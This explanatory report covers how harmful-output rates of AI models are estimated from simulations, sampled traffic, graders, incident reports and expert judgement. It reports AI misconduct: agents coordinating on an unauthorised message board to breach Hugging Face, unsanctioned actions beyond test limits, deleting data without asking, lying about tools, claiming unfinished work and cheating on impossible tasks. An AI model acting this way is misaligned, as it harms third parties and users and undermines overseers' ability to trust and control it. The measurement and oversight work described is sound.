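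This score gives common behaviours much more influence than rare ones. An error by a factor of two counts about 100 times as much at 200 per 100,000 as at 2 per 100,000. One category was therefore enough to decide which method did better on average. Excluding fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average score, while excluding lying about tools would have more than doubled its deficit. The researchers also initially entered the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. That error favoured the simulation and gave a *p*-value of 0.20.

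Errors measured as ratios give all categories equal influence. The figures below come from the published rates for GPT-5.4.

| | Simulation | Old rate carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Forecasts within a factor of two | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Largest error | 21-fold | 5-fold |

The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories where the old rate was wrong by at least that much. In the other nine categories, the simulation had the smaller error in three. Its main advantage is that it can predict a change, which a forecast based on the old rate never does. When GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking, the earlier record was useless as a forecast.

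The simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts is also less certain than it first looked. Its rate forecasts scored better in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they say the result should not count as confirmation.

### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product or because users send different messages to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This replay uses the same model and conversations as real use, so any difference from the measured rate must come from the replay or from sampling noise. They estimated the effect of changed traffic by comparing this replay with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations. The two errors can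 partly cancel each other.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and the product. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers had sampled replies through different software from what serves users, a setup they have since changed. Web searches and other tools are also hard to reproduce, because their results depend on the outside world at the time.

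The small effect of changed traffic is encouraging, but the versions were similar and came out only a few months apart. If a new model could do something that no earlier one could, such as make payments, the old conversations would contain no requests for it. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after such a change.

Forecast accuracy also depends on which weeks the old conversations come from, because the rates drift even while the same version is in use. The researchers sampled from a long period to get a broad mix of conversations, but they now think recent traffic may give better forecasts.

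OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses simulation to predict changes in rates instead of absolute rates. It compares a simulation of the new model with one of GPT-5.5, so that faults common to both largely cancel. The GPT-5.4 figures allow a rough check of this method. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying the old measured rate of 17.8 by the same factor, 1.76, gives 31, which is closer to the true rate of 39.0 than the simulated rate or the old rate alone. Across the nine categories of disallowed content that allow this calculation, the median error is about 1.25-fold, compared with 1.5-fold for the simulation and 1.4-fold for the old rate. Nobody registered this combination in advance and nine categories are few, but it seems a sensible way to use both sources.

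### Using old counts as a prior

The old rate's success suggests that a developer who updates a chance model should normally start from the previous version's record. But the prior should be much weaker than the size of that record implies. The old rates were typically off by a factor of about 2.1 (root mean square error on the logarithmic scale). A beta prior with that spread has a first parameter of about 2, so it counts as much as about two observed harmful outputs.

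At an old rate of 10 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 turns would have contained about 20 harmful outputs. Using all 20 as the prior would give the old record about ten times too much weight. A prior worth two harmful outputs at this rate is Beta(2, 19,998), the same prior the analyst assigned to the expert in the invented example. The three earlier rates for hateful content implied a similar weight of nearly three harmful outputs.

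This weight equals more turns when the behaviour is rarer. It equals 20,000 turns at a rate of 10 per 100,000, and 200,000 turns at 1 per 100,000. A developer could grade enough new conversations to outweigh the old record within days if the behaviour is common, but the old record could influence the estimate for weeks if it is rare. The developer should therefore check more carefully whether anything relevant has changed when the behaviour is rare.

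The factor of 2.1 comes from one release and includes some sampling noise, especially in the rarest categories. A developer with more releases could estimate it separately for each type of behaviour. The rate of fabricated facts changed only 1.2-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the rate of lying about tools changed more than threefold, so a single prior weight for all 20 categories would be crude.

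A simulation or an expert can still improve on the old rate, but the old rate is an easy standard for comparison. If an expert's forecasts are no closer to the deployment rates than the old rates are, the developer gains little from them, except where a behaviour is new.

### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools to act on files, websites and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems during a test could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this method on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees.

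When the imitating model had no extra information, a judge model comparing a simulated and a real continuation of the same task mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The rate was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family.

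The GPT-5.6 simulation predicted an increase in actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its employees. This supports the predicted increase, though OpenAI warns that its employees use the model differently from customers.

OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with real traffic because it had changed the simulation. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted that about 56 in 100,000 turns would break the harassment policy, before any filters outside the model. The GPT-5.6 card predicted 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6. Its comparison of simulations found no significant change in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably comes from a change in how OpenAI measured harassment. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomes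 the attention to real traffic but points out that many measurements are incompatible with those in earlier system cards.

A developer could avoid this problem by running the old and new graders on the same stored sample whenever the grading method changes. Without that comparison, nobody can use the new counts to update the old estimate, because the two measure different quantities.

### Public conversations as a substitute

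Outside auditors usually can't see a developer's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. This public collection comes from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share their chats. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT traffic. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

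Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the errors were equally likely in both directions, a beta prior with that spread would count for about as much as observing one harmful output. An auditor could use such a prediction to judge whether to expect 1 or 100 cases in a sample, but not whether the developer has met a limit of 10.

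Prediction errors for six behaviours were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. These behaviours, such as claiming to have finished work that it hasn't, mostly occur when a model uses tools or does long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, so they offer few occasions for such behaviour. The real rates came from ChatGPT, and WildChat would probably predict the rates for dedicated coding agents even less accurately.

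Outsiders also lack access to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's graders use this reasoning to judge, for example, whether a model knew that a claim was false. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The effect was small for some behaviours, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes behaviours like this very hard to measure without the reasoning.

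WildChat may be more useful for comparing models than for estimating a rate. Sheahan and Carroll used a grader to look for any misaligned behaviour in replies from 15 models by four developers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating risky conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This shows only that the two tests agree, since neither ranking could be checked against real rates from all four developers.

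### Sampling traffic after release

Once a model is in use, the developer can estimate the rate of harmful outputs directly. The simplest way is to grade a random sample of conversations. But if the true rate is 4 per 100,000, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain 0.4 harmful ones on average, and most samples of that size would contain none.

Developers can find more cases by sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for it afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Each day, the system estimates what share of all views goes to images and videos that break a policy. Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and items with higher scores or more views are more likely to be selected. A language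 model then labels the selected items.

The correction is inverse-probability weighting. If the system had a 1 in 200 chance of selecting an item, that item stands for 200 like it. For conversations, which count once each, the estimated rate is

Σ(*y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ) / Σ(1/*π*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if the sampled conversation *i* is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *π*ᵢ is the probability of selecting it. Pinterest also multiplies each term by the item's number of views. Every conversation must have some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out whatever the risk score misses entirely.

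In this invented example, a developer has a log of 1 million conversations and can afford to grade 10,000.

| Risk score | In the log | Graded | Each stands for | Harmful ones found | Estimated harmful in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Low | 990,000 | 5,000 | 198 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 4 per 100,000, based on 20 harmful conversations instead of the 0.4 that a plain random sample would be expected to contain. In Pinterest's daily samples, risk weighting raised the share of violating items 6- to 11-fold compared with sampling by views alone.

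The estimate is unreliable if the risk score misses some kinds of harm. A single harmful conversation in the low-risk sample would count as 198 harmful ones and raise the estimate from 4 to about 24 per 100,000. By the rule of three, 5,000 clean conversations are still compatible with a rate of up to 60 per 100,000 in the low-risk group. The usual confidence interval formula would not reflect this uncertainty, because it measures variation among the low-risk results, which are all zero. Conversations using a new jailbreak that the safety models don't detect would fall in this group, so the developer should grade many more low-risk conversations than it would based on risk scores alone.

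Dobi and colleagues use the risk scores only to select items, not to label them. If the scores get worse, the estimates become less precise but should remain unbiased. When Pinterest updates the scoring model, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that the estimates agree.

Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas, which is enough to detect a week-to-week change of 5 to 6.5% under favourable assumptions. The researchers estimate that a language-model developer with a harmful-output rate of 4 per 100,000 would need about 15 million randomly sampled conversations a day to detect a 6% change, so detecting a doubling is a more realistic target.

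Dobi and colleagues found that much of the day-to-day variation came from labelling errors and changes in the mix of topics, which larger samples don't remove.

### Correcting for grader error

A grader can miss harmful outputs and flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If the true rate is 4 per 100,000, the sensitivity 90% and the false-positive rate 0.1%, the grader flags

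4 × 0.9 + 99,996 × 0.001 = 103.6

outputs per 100,000, or about 104. The raw count is about 26 times the true rate, although the grader is right about 99.9% of outputs.

The Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists devised for screening tests in 1978, corrects for both errors:

true rate = (flagged rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

Here *r* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false-positive rate. With the figures above, the correction gives (0.001036 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 4 per 100,000. It works only if the analyst knows *f* almost exactly.

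| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected estimate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 15 |
| 0.10% | 4 |
| 0.11% | −7 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points nearly quadruples the estimate or makes it negative. The assumed sensitivity matters far less. Lowering it from 90% to 80% would raise the estimate only from 4 to 4.5.

To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check the grader on about 380,000 harmless outputs. Even if the analyst knew *f* exactly, chance variation in the number of flags in a sample of 100,000 would give the corrected estimate a margin of error of about ±22 per 100,000, more than five times the rate of harmful outputs.

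It is usually better for people to review the flagged outputs. In the example, they would read about 104 and confirm 3 or 4 as harmful. Dividing the expected 3.6 by the sensitivity of 90% gives 4 again, and the result no longer depends on the false-positive rate. It still depends on the reviewers' accuracy and on an estimate of how many harmful outputs the grader missed.

A grader's sensitivity is hard to measure because there are few known harmful outputs to test it on. OpenAI tested the grader it uses for its coding agents on 21 real transcripts that people had judged severe, running it ten times on each. The grader flagged them 97.6% of the time, but the rate was only 69% on 63 borderline transcripts. Twenty-one transcripts are too few to rule out a 10% miss rate on severe cases, and many of the harmful outputs in deployment may be borderline.

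Risk-weighted sampling can magnify the effect of false positives on the estimate. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the grader would wrongly flag about 5 of the 5,000 low-risk conversations in the earlier example. Each represents 198 conversations, so the 5 flags would add 99 per 100,000 to the estimate. The developer should therefore have people check every flag in the low-risk group.

A developer using a chance model can put priors on *r* and *f* as well as on the chance itself. The estimate then cannot be negative, and its range includes uncertainty about the grader. Dobi and colleagues offer the Rogan-Gladen formula as an option, but in daily use they prefer to leave the estimate uncorrected and monitor labelling errors separately.

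The OpenAI rates put some limits on these errors. If a grader flags 4.6 replies per 100,000 for extremist content, its false-positive rate can't be much above 4.6 per 100,000, because at that rate every flag would be wrong. Graders for the rare categories must therefore be far more specific than the one in the example. The false-positive rate could be higher for fabricated facts, where the grader flags 322 replies per 100,000, and OpenAI says its grader for this category is known to be less precise.

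Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release, so they tested how well the simulation predicts the grader's labels, including its errors. A constant rate of false positives would make the rates before and after release look more alike than they are. For example, if a grader wrongly flags 20 in 100,000 replies and the true rate quadruples from 2 to 8 in 100,000, the flagged rate rises only from about 22 to 28.

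### Rates that developers have published

Few of the rates that developers publish come from live traffic. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards give forecasts for each model without its other safeguards, and OpenAI's 2025 mental health figures describe signs that users showed. The table lists rates that OpenAI and Anthropic measured in real conversations with their models.

| What the grader counted | Rate | Sample |
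|---|---|---|
| Hateful content from GPT-5.4 (Williams and colleagues) | 39.0 per 100,000 turns | About 700,000 ChatGPT conversations, March 2026 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm from GPT-5.4 (Williams and colleagues) | 3.7 per 100,000 turns | The same |
| Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality (Anthropic) | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, December 2025 |
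| Severe potential to distort a user's actions (Anthropic) | 1 in 6,000 conversations | The same |

The Anthropic rates come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't their own or to actions at odds with their values. The researchers counted these conversations whether or not the harm occurred. Anthropic published the first rate in its summary, and BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports the second.

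One in 1,300 is about 77 per 100,000. This rate for Claude is about twice the ChatGPT rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because one measures harm and the other hateful content, and one is a share of conversations and the other a share of turns. The December sample also mixed several versions of Claude. According to the newsletter theslowai, about 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

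With 1.5 million conversations, a rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 1,150 flagged cases, so sampling error is about 6% either way. Grader error could be much larger. The same newsletter says that Anthropic's graders agreed with people more than 95% of the time, but with harm this rare, that figure isn't enough to estimate how many of the flagged conversations people would confirm.

The Decoder, a news site, reports that conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic doesn't know why, but suggests that its users may have changed or become more willing to discuss sensitive subjects.

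Future changes in OpenAI's rates may be harder to interpret too. In September 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. This could provide much more data on agents, but OpenAI says the new model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the grader misses more misaligned behaviour, the measured rate could fall even if the true rate stays the same.

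## Incident reports: events counted without a known total

People outside AI companies can't sample live traffic, so they mostly learn about harmful outputs from incident reports. These cover only events that somebody noticed and reported, often with no record of how many conversations took place.

Many harmful outputs go unreported because nobody has a reason to complain about them. Dobi and colleagues note that some Pinterest users don't report violating content because they were looking for it. Confirmed user reports at Pinterest correlated only weakly with violating content's share of views. Similarly, a user who jailbreaks a model to get dangerous instructions is unlikely to report receiving them.

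People are more likely to report severe events, and journalists are more likely to cover them. Suppose a model produces 600 harmful outputs, 10 of them severe. If people report 5 of the severe ones and 1 of the other 590, severe cases make up five sixths of the reports but less than 2% of the harmful outputs.

Reports can also arrive late. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, mentions an incident from May 2026 in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Nobody publicly linked it to OpenAI until Reuters did months later. Counts for recent months are therefore likely to rise, and an apparent fall in incidents may only reflect this delay.

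### What databases and reporting duties count

Several public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions and groups articles about the same event under one entry. AIAAIC is an independent repository of incidents and controversies, and the OECD gathers news items on AI incidents on its OECD.AI portal. None of them records how often people used the systems involved, so none supplies the denominator for an incident rate. An analyst can calculate what share of the entries concern chatbots, but that share doesn't measure the risk of using one.

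METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, keeps a more specialised list. It has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list shows that such behaviour has occurred at several companies, but there is no known total to divide the 44 incidents by. METR wants the companies to track incidents systematically.

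A California law, SB 53, has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. According to METR (2026), the law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

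According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a report must contain the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. The guide does not list the number of conversations or agent runs. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will provide anonymised, aggregated information once a year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Outsiders may then have a count of incidents, but they will still need the total number of conversations or runs from another source.

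Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. By default, they do this every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The summaries are required even if nobody has noticed an event, but they don't have to include usage figures.

The legal definition of an incident leaves out most harmful outputs. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York (whose law takes effect in January 2027) and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring,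 but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident also centres on harm, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't require developers to include a usage total with each report.

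In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators whom OpenAI had given access. California's count of reports could therefore be zero even after a breach that made international news.

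Arnold and Llerena object that, without the information a report should provide, nobody can judge whether an event involved deception or showed increased risk. They propose requiring reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields or expose security failures. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Both changes would bring more events into the count, but the count still wouldn't give a rate unless developers also supplied a total.

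### Why more reports don't settle the rate

Even with a known total, incident reports can't determine the rate of harmful outputs by themselves. Let *N* be the number of conversations, *p* the chance that a conversation contains a harmful output, and *q* the reported fraction, which is the share of harmful conversations that somebody reports. The expected number of reports is

*N* × *p* × *q*.

Dividing the number of reports by *N* gives an estimate of the product *pq*. Suppose there are 6 reports from 10 million conversations, or 0.6 per million. If people report half of the harmful conversations, the true rate *p* is 1.2 per million. If they report 1%, it is 60 per million. Both predict the same number of reports, so the reports can't be used to choose between them. Statisticians say that *p* is not identifiable from such data.

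Collecting more reports makes the estimate of *pq* more precise but leaves the gap between the two explanations unchanged.

| Reports and conversations | 95% interval for the reported rate, per million | True rate if half are reported, per million | True rate if 1% are reported, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 10 million | 0.22 to 1.3 | 1.2 | 60 |
| 60 in 100 million | 0.46 to 0.77 | 1.2 | 60 |
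| 600 in 1 billion | 0.55 to 0.65 | 1.2 | 60 |

A chance model has the same problem. If an analyst updates a beta prior with incident reports as if they were a complete count, the posterior will narrow around 0.6 per million as more data comes in. That is the chance that a conversation produces a report, and the chance that it contains a harmful output could be a hundred times higher.

Since the reported fraction *q* can't exceed 1, the reports imply a true rate of at least 0.6 per million, apart from sampling error and false reports. Reports can also reveal a change in the rate if *q* stays the same. For example, if reports double while traffic is constant, the rate has probably doubled.

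That condition is hard to rely on after a famous incident. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta publicised incidents in which their own agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had its own incident in July, began checking its past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. More searching and more willingness to disclose would increase the number of known incidents even if the agents behaved as before.

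For the worst outcomes, the reported fraction may be close to 1, because an event that killed more than 50 people would be hard to overlook. But Arnold and Llerena point out that a reporting law limited to such events would give the government little new information. Broader duties would cover events that are more useful to know about, and a larger and less predictable share of those would go unreported.

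### Finding the reported fraction

To estimate a rate from reports, an analyst needs other evidence about how many events go unreported. The most direct source is an audit sample, in which someone grades randomly chosen conversations whether or not anyone reported them. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a true rate of 60 per million would produce 6 harmful ones on average, while a rate of 1.2 per million would produce 0.12. If the audit finds none, a rate of 60 per million is very hard to believe, since it would produce that result only about once in 400 samples. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 30 per million, so the reported fraction is probably at least 2%.

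The auditor needs access to the traffic and must use the same definition of harm as the people who file reports. Once the auditor has estimated the fraction of harmful outputs that get reported, incident reports can help track the rate until the next audit, provided people's reporting habits don't change.

Two independent reporting channels can reveal the number of missed events without a random sample. Suppose users report 60 harmful conversations, a developer's monitoring system finds 40, and 12 appear in both lists. The monitor found 12 of the 60 that users reported, or 20%. If it also finds 20% of all harmful conversations, its 40 must come from a total of

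60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. It assumes that both lists cover the same period, that the analyst can tell when two reports describe the same event, and that appearing in one list doesn't make an event more likely to appear in the other. The last assumption often fails because severe events are more likely to appear in both lists. Suppose there are 100 severe events and 900 mild ones, and each list includes half of the severe events and 1% of the mild ones. Each list then has about 59 events, about 25 of them appear in both, and the estimated total is about 139 instead of 1,000.

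Two databases that rely on the same newspapers are even less independent. A better pair of sources might be a developer's monitoring and reports from the organisations that its agents affect. Hugging Face detected the July breach itself and disclosed it five days before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. This pairing doesn't work when a model gives dangerous instructions to a willing user, because there may be no victim to report the event until much later.

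If neither an audit nor a second channel is available, an expert can put a prior on the reported fraction. Suppose the expert is 95% sure that people report between 1% and 50% of harmful conversations, and the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred near 7%. The reported rate of 0.6 per million then implies a true rate of about 8.5 per million, with a 95% range of 1.2 to 60. Without other information about the true rate, more reports will not narrow this range, because its width comes entirely from the expert's uncertainty about *q*.

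The expert's prior is more useful when combined with an audit. If the analyst adds the audit of 100,000 conversations that found no harmful ones, the estimate falls to about 5 per million and the top of the range falls from 60 to about 20 per million. A small random sample can therefore provide information that reports from a billion conversations can't. Without the audit, the expert would need some basis for the prior, such as reporting rates for similar harms, but people may report a new kind of harm quite differently.

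### One breach or 700 attacks

The Hugging Face breach shows that events can be hard to count even with detailed records. OpenAI let the researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examine transcripts of the agents' work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of those went on to take part in the attack. The correct count depends on whether the question is about the breach itself, the agents that used the board or those that joined the attack.

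| Question | Count | Total |
|---|---|---|
| How many coordinated attacks on Hugging Face were there? | 1 | 1 set of test runs |
| How many agents on the message board took part? | About 700 | About 1,200 |
| How many of all the agents launched took part? | About 700 | Tens of thousands |
| How many reports did California require? | 0 | None stated |

Of the 1,200 agents that had found the message board, 700 attacked, or 58%. The share among all the agents OpenAI launched is lower, but it can't be calculated exactly because the investigators give the total only as "tens of thousands". It would be 3.5% if the total was 20,000 and 1.4% if it was 50,000.

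The 1,200 agents didn't act independently, so the margin of error on the 58% is larger than the 3 or so percentage points it would be if they had. The attack grew out of joint projects on the message board, where agents shared findings and assigned each other tasks. In another test where no agent started a board, perhaps none would have attacked anyone. For forecasting the number of separate breaches, the 700 participants are much closer to one observation than to 700.

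The count of 700 is still useful for other purposes. It suggests that agents will often join in when they meet others already attacking a target, which matters to a developer deciding whether to let agents communicate. The number of agents that join also affects how much damage one breach could cause. An analyst could separately model the chance that a test leads to a coordinated attack and the chance that an agent joins an attack already under way.

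To estimate the chance of a coordinated attack, the analyst would need to know how many comparable tests OpenAI had run and whether any had gone wrong unnoticed. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, about two months before this tendency led to a publicly reported breach.

To check their own records, the investigators also audited a random sample of 100 messages from the board, trying to find the agent action behind each one in their transcripts. From this, they concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, up to about 3% of the board's messages could have come from agents outside the dataset, by the rule of three. The check also couldn't detect communication elsewhere, although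 other searches suggested there was little of it.

None of these figures estimates the rate in ordinary use. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against cyber misuse turned off. Many agents also had tasks that were accidentally impossible, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat.

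### Nineteen actions in ten test runs

AISI's July incident has a known total, because the institute searched every run of the test. *Incident Report*, published by AISI in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity challenge given to seven models over 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond what the test allowed. The institute found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

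| Models | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

The incident can therefore be described as 8% of runs or as 0.16 actions per run. The second figure does not mean that 16% of runs went wrong, because some runs contained more than one action. If the 19 actions had occurred independently across the runs, about 18 runs would have contained at least one, but only 10 did. AISI says the actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

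Even the ten runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left. If the first agent had behaved differently, some of the later runs might have been harmless. The count of affected runs would be easier to interpret if each run started without access to anything the others had left.

The overall figure of 8% also depends on how many runs each model had. If Mythos 5 had been in all 122 runs and behaved the same way, the figure would have been about 21%. The 44 clean runs from the five other models are weak evidence of safety, since they are still compatible with a chance of nearly 7% per run. With so few runs each, those models could also differ considerably from one another.

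This case gives a rare estimate of a reported fraction. On 28 July, a security alert led AISI's staff to one run. They then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading, and found unsanctioned actions in nine more. Without that review, the institute might have reported one affected run instead of ten. A single incident is not enough to justify using one in ten as a general correction, especially as the alert came from general security monitoring not designed to watch the test. But the case does show that a count can depend heavily on whether anyone searches the records after the first discovery.

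The 8% applies to a test with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters turned off. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. A developer could use the result to decide what to monitor in ordinary use, but would need new data to estimate the rate there.

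### Probabilities taken from the news

In *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026) tried to build probability models directly from an incident database, using news items in the OECD.AI archive. After they remove duplicates, a small language model extracts details from each item, such as the AI system involved, its purpose, the hazard and the people at risk. They chose this model after testing three candidates on 100 hand-labelled news items. Rules based on the EU AI Act then assign each case to one of four risk levels, and a program turns the counts into probabilities.

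For facial recognition systems, the program gives a probability of 0.333 for unacceptable risk, 0.167 for high risk, 0.167 for limited risk and 0.333 for minimal risk. These are shares of the news items about facial recognition in the dataset, so a third of those items describe a use that the rules class as unacceptable. The figures don't measure how likely a facial recognition system is to cause harm, or how often people use such systems without incident.

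The four probabilities could come from as few as six news items, split two, one, one and two. If two of six items showed unacceptable risk, a 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 4% to 78%. In one of the researchers' examples, the program issues a warning if this share reaches 30%. If the dataset had only six items, one more article about a harmless use would lower the share from 33% to 29% and cancel the warning, although the technology had not changed.

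Other probabilities in the model describe how often two features occur together, such as a hazard and its cause. Fumagalli and colleagues define the probability of a source given a target as the number of cases with both, divided by the number with the source. As printed, this formula gives the probability of the target given the source, which can be very different. For example, if poor training appears in 20 news items, wrongful rejection of job applicants in 10, and both together in 8, then 80% of the rejection items mention poor training, but only 40% of the poor-training items mention rejection.

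The model also can't rank technologies by how dangerous they are to use, because the press may cover a larger share of the harms from some than from others. Suppose one system causes harm in 1 in 1,000 uses and the press covers 1 in 10,000 of those harms. Another causes harm in 1 in 100,000 uses, but the press covers 1 in 100. If people use both equally often, both will produce the same number of news items, even though the first is a hundred times as likely to cause harm.

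Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that too few news items or a biased selection could make the results unreliable. They present the program as a demonstration and suggest adding more news sources and expert reports. More news would make the shares more stable but wouldn't show how much harm never reaches the news. The model is better suited to finding which combinations of system, purpose and hazard have already caused harm, so that a developer can test for them. To estimate how often these combinations cause harm, the developer would need usage figures and a separate estimate of the share of cases that reach the news.

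## Expert judgement: how probabilities are elicited and how well they hold up

An analyst who has incident reports but no audit must ask an expert what share of harmful conversations people report. A developer about to release a model may have to ask experts to estimate the harmful-output rate itself. The resulting estimate depends on the wording of the question, the choice of experts and the method of combining their answers. Fields that often lack data, such as nuclear safety and conservation, have developed procedures for eliciting and combining expert judgements.

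### The IDEA protocol

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a procedure with four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study the question, ask about anything unclear and privately write down an estimate. A facilitator then shows them each other's answers and leads a discussion. They compare evidence and check that they have all read the question in the same way, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically.

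To estimate a quantity, the expert gives, in this order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Asking for the extremes first keeps the expert from anchoring on the best guess. For the probability of a single event, the protocol omits the confidence question, because the expert would be giving a probability about a probability.

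Hemming and colleagues recommend asking for frequencies and stating the time, place and units. To estimate a harmful-output rate, an analyst might ask, "Out of 1 million conversations drawn at random from the model's first month of ordinary use, how many will contain an output that breaks this policy?" Suppose an expert answers 10 at the lowest, 500 at the highest and 100 as a best guess, and is 80% sure the true count lies between 10 and 500. Another expert may be only 60% sure of their range, so the analyst has to convert both ranges to the same confidence level, such as 90%. Stretching the first expert's range in proportion gives −1 to 550, but a count can't be negative. Stretching it on a logarithmic scale gives about 7 to 610, and both ends of that range are possible counts.

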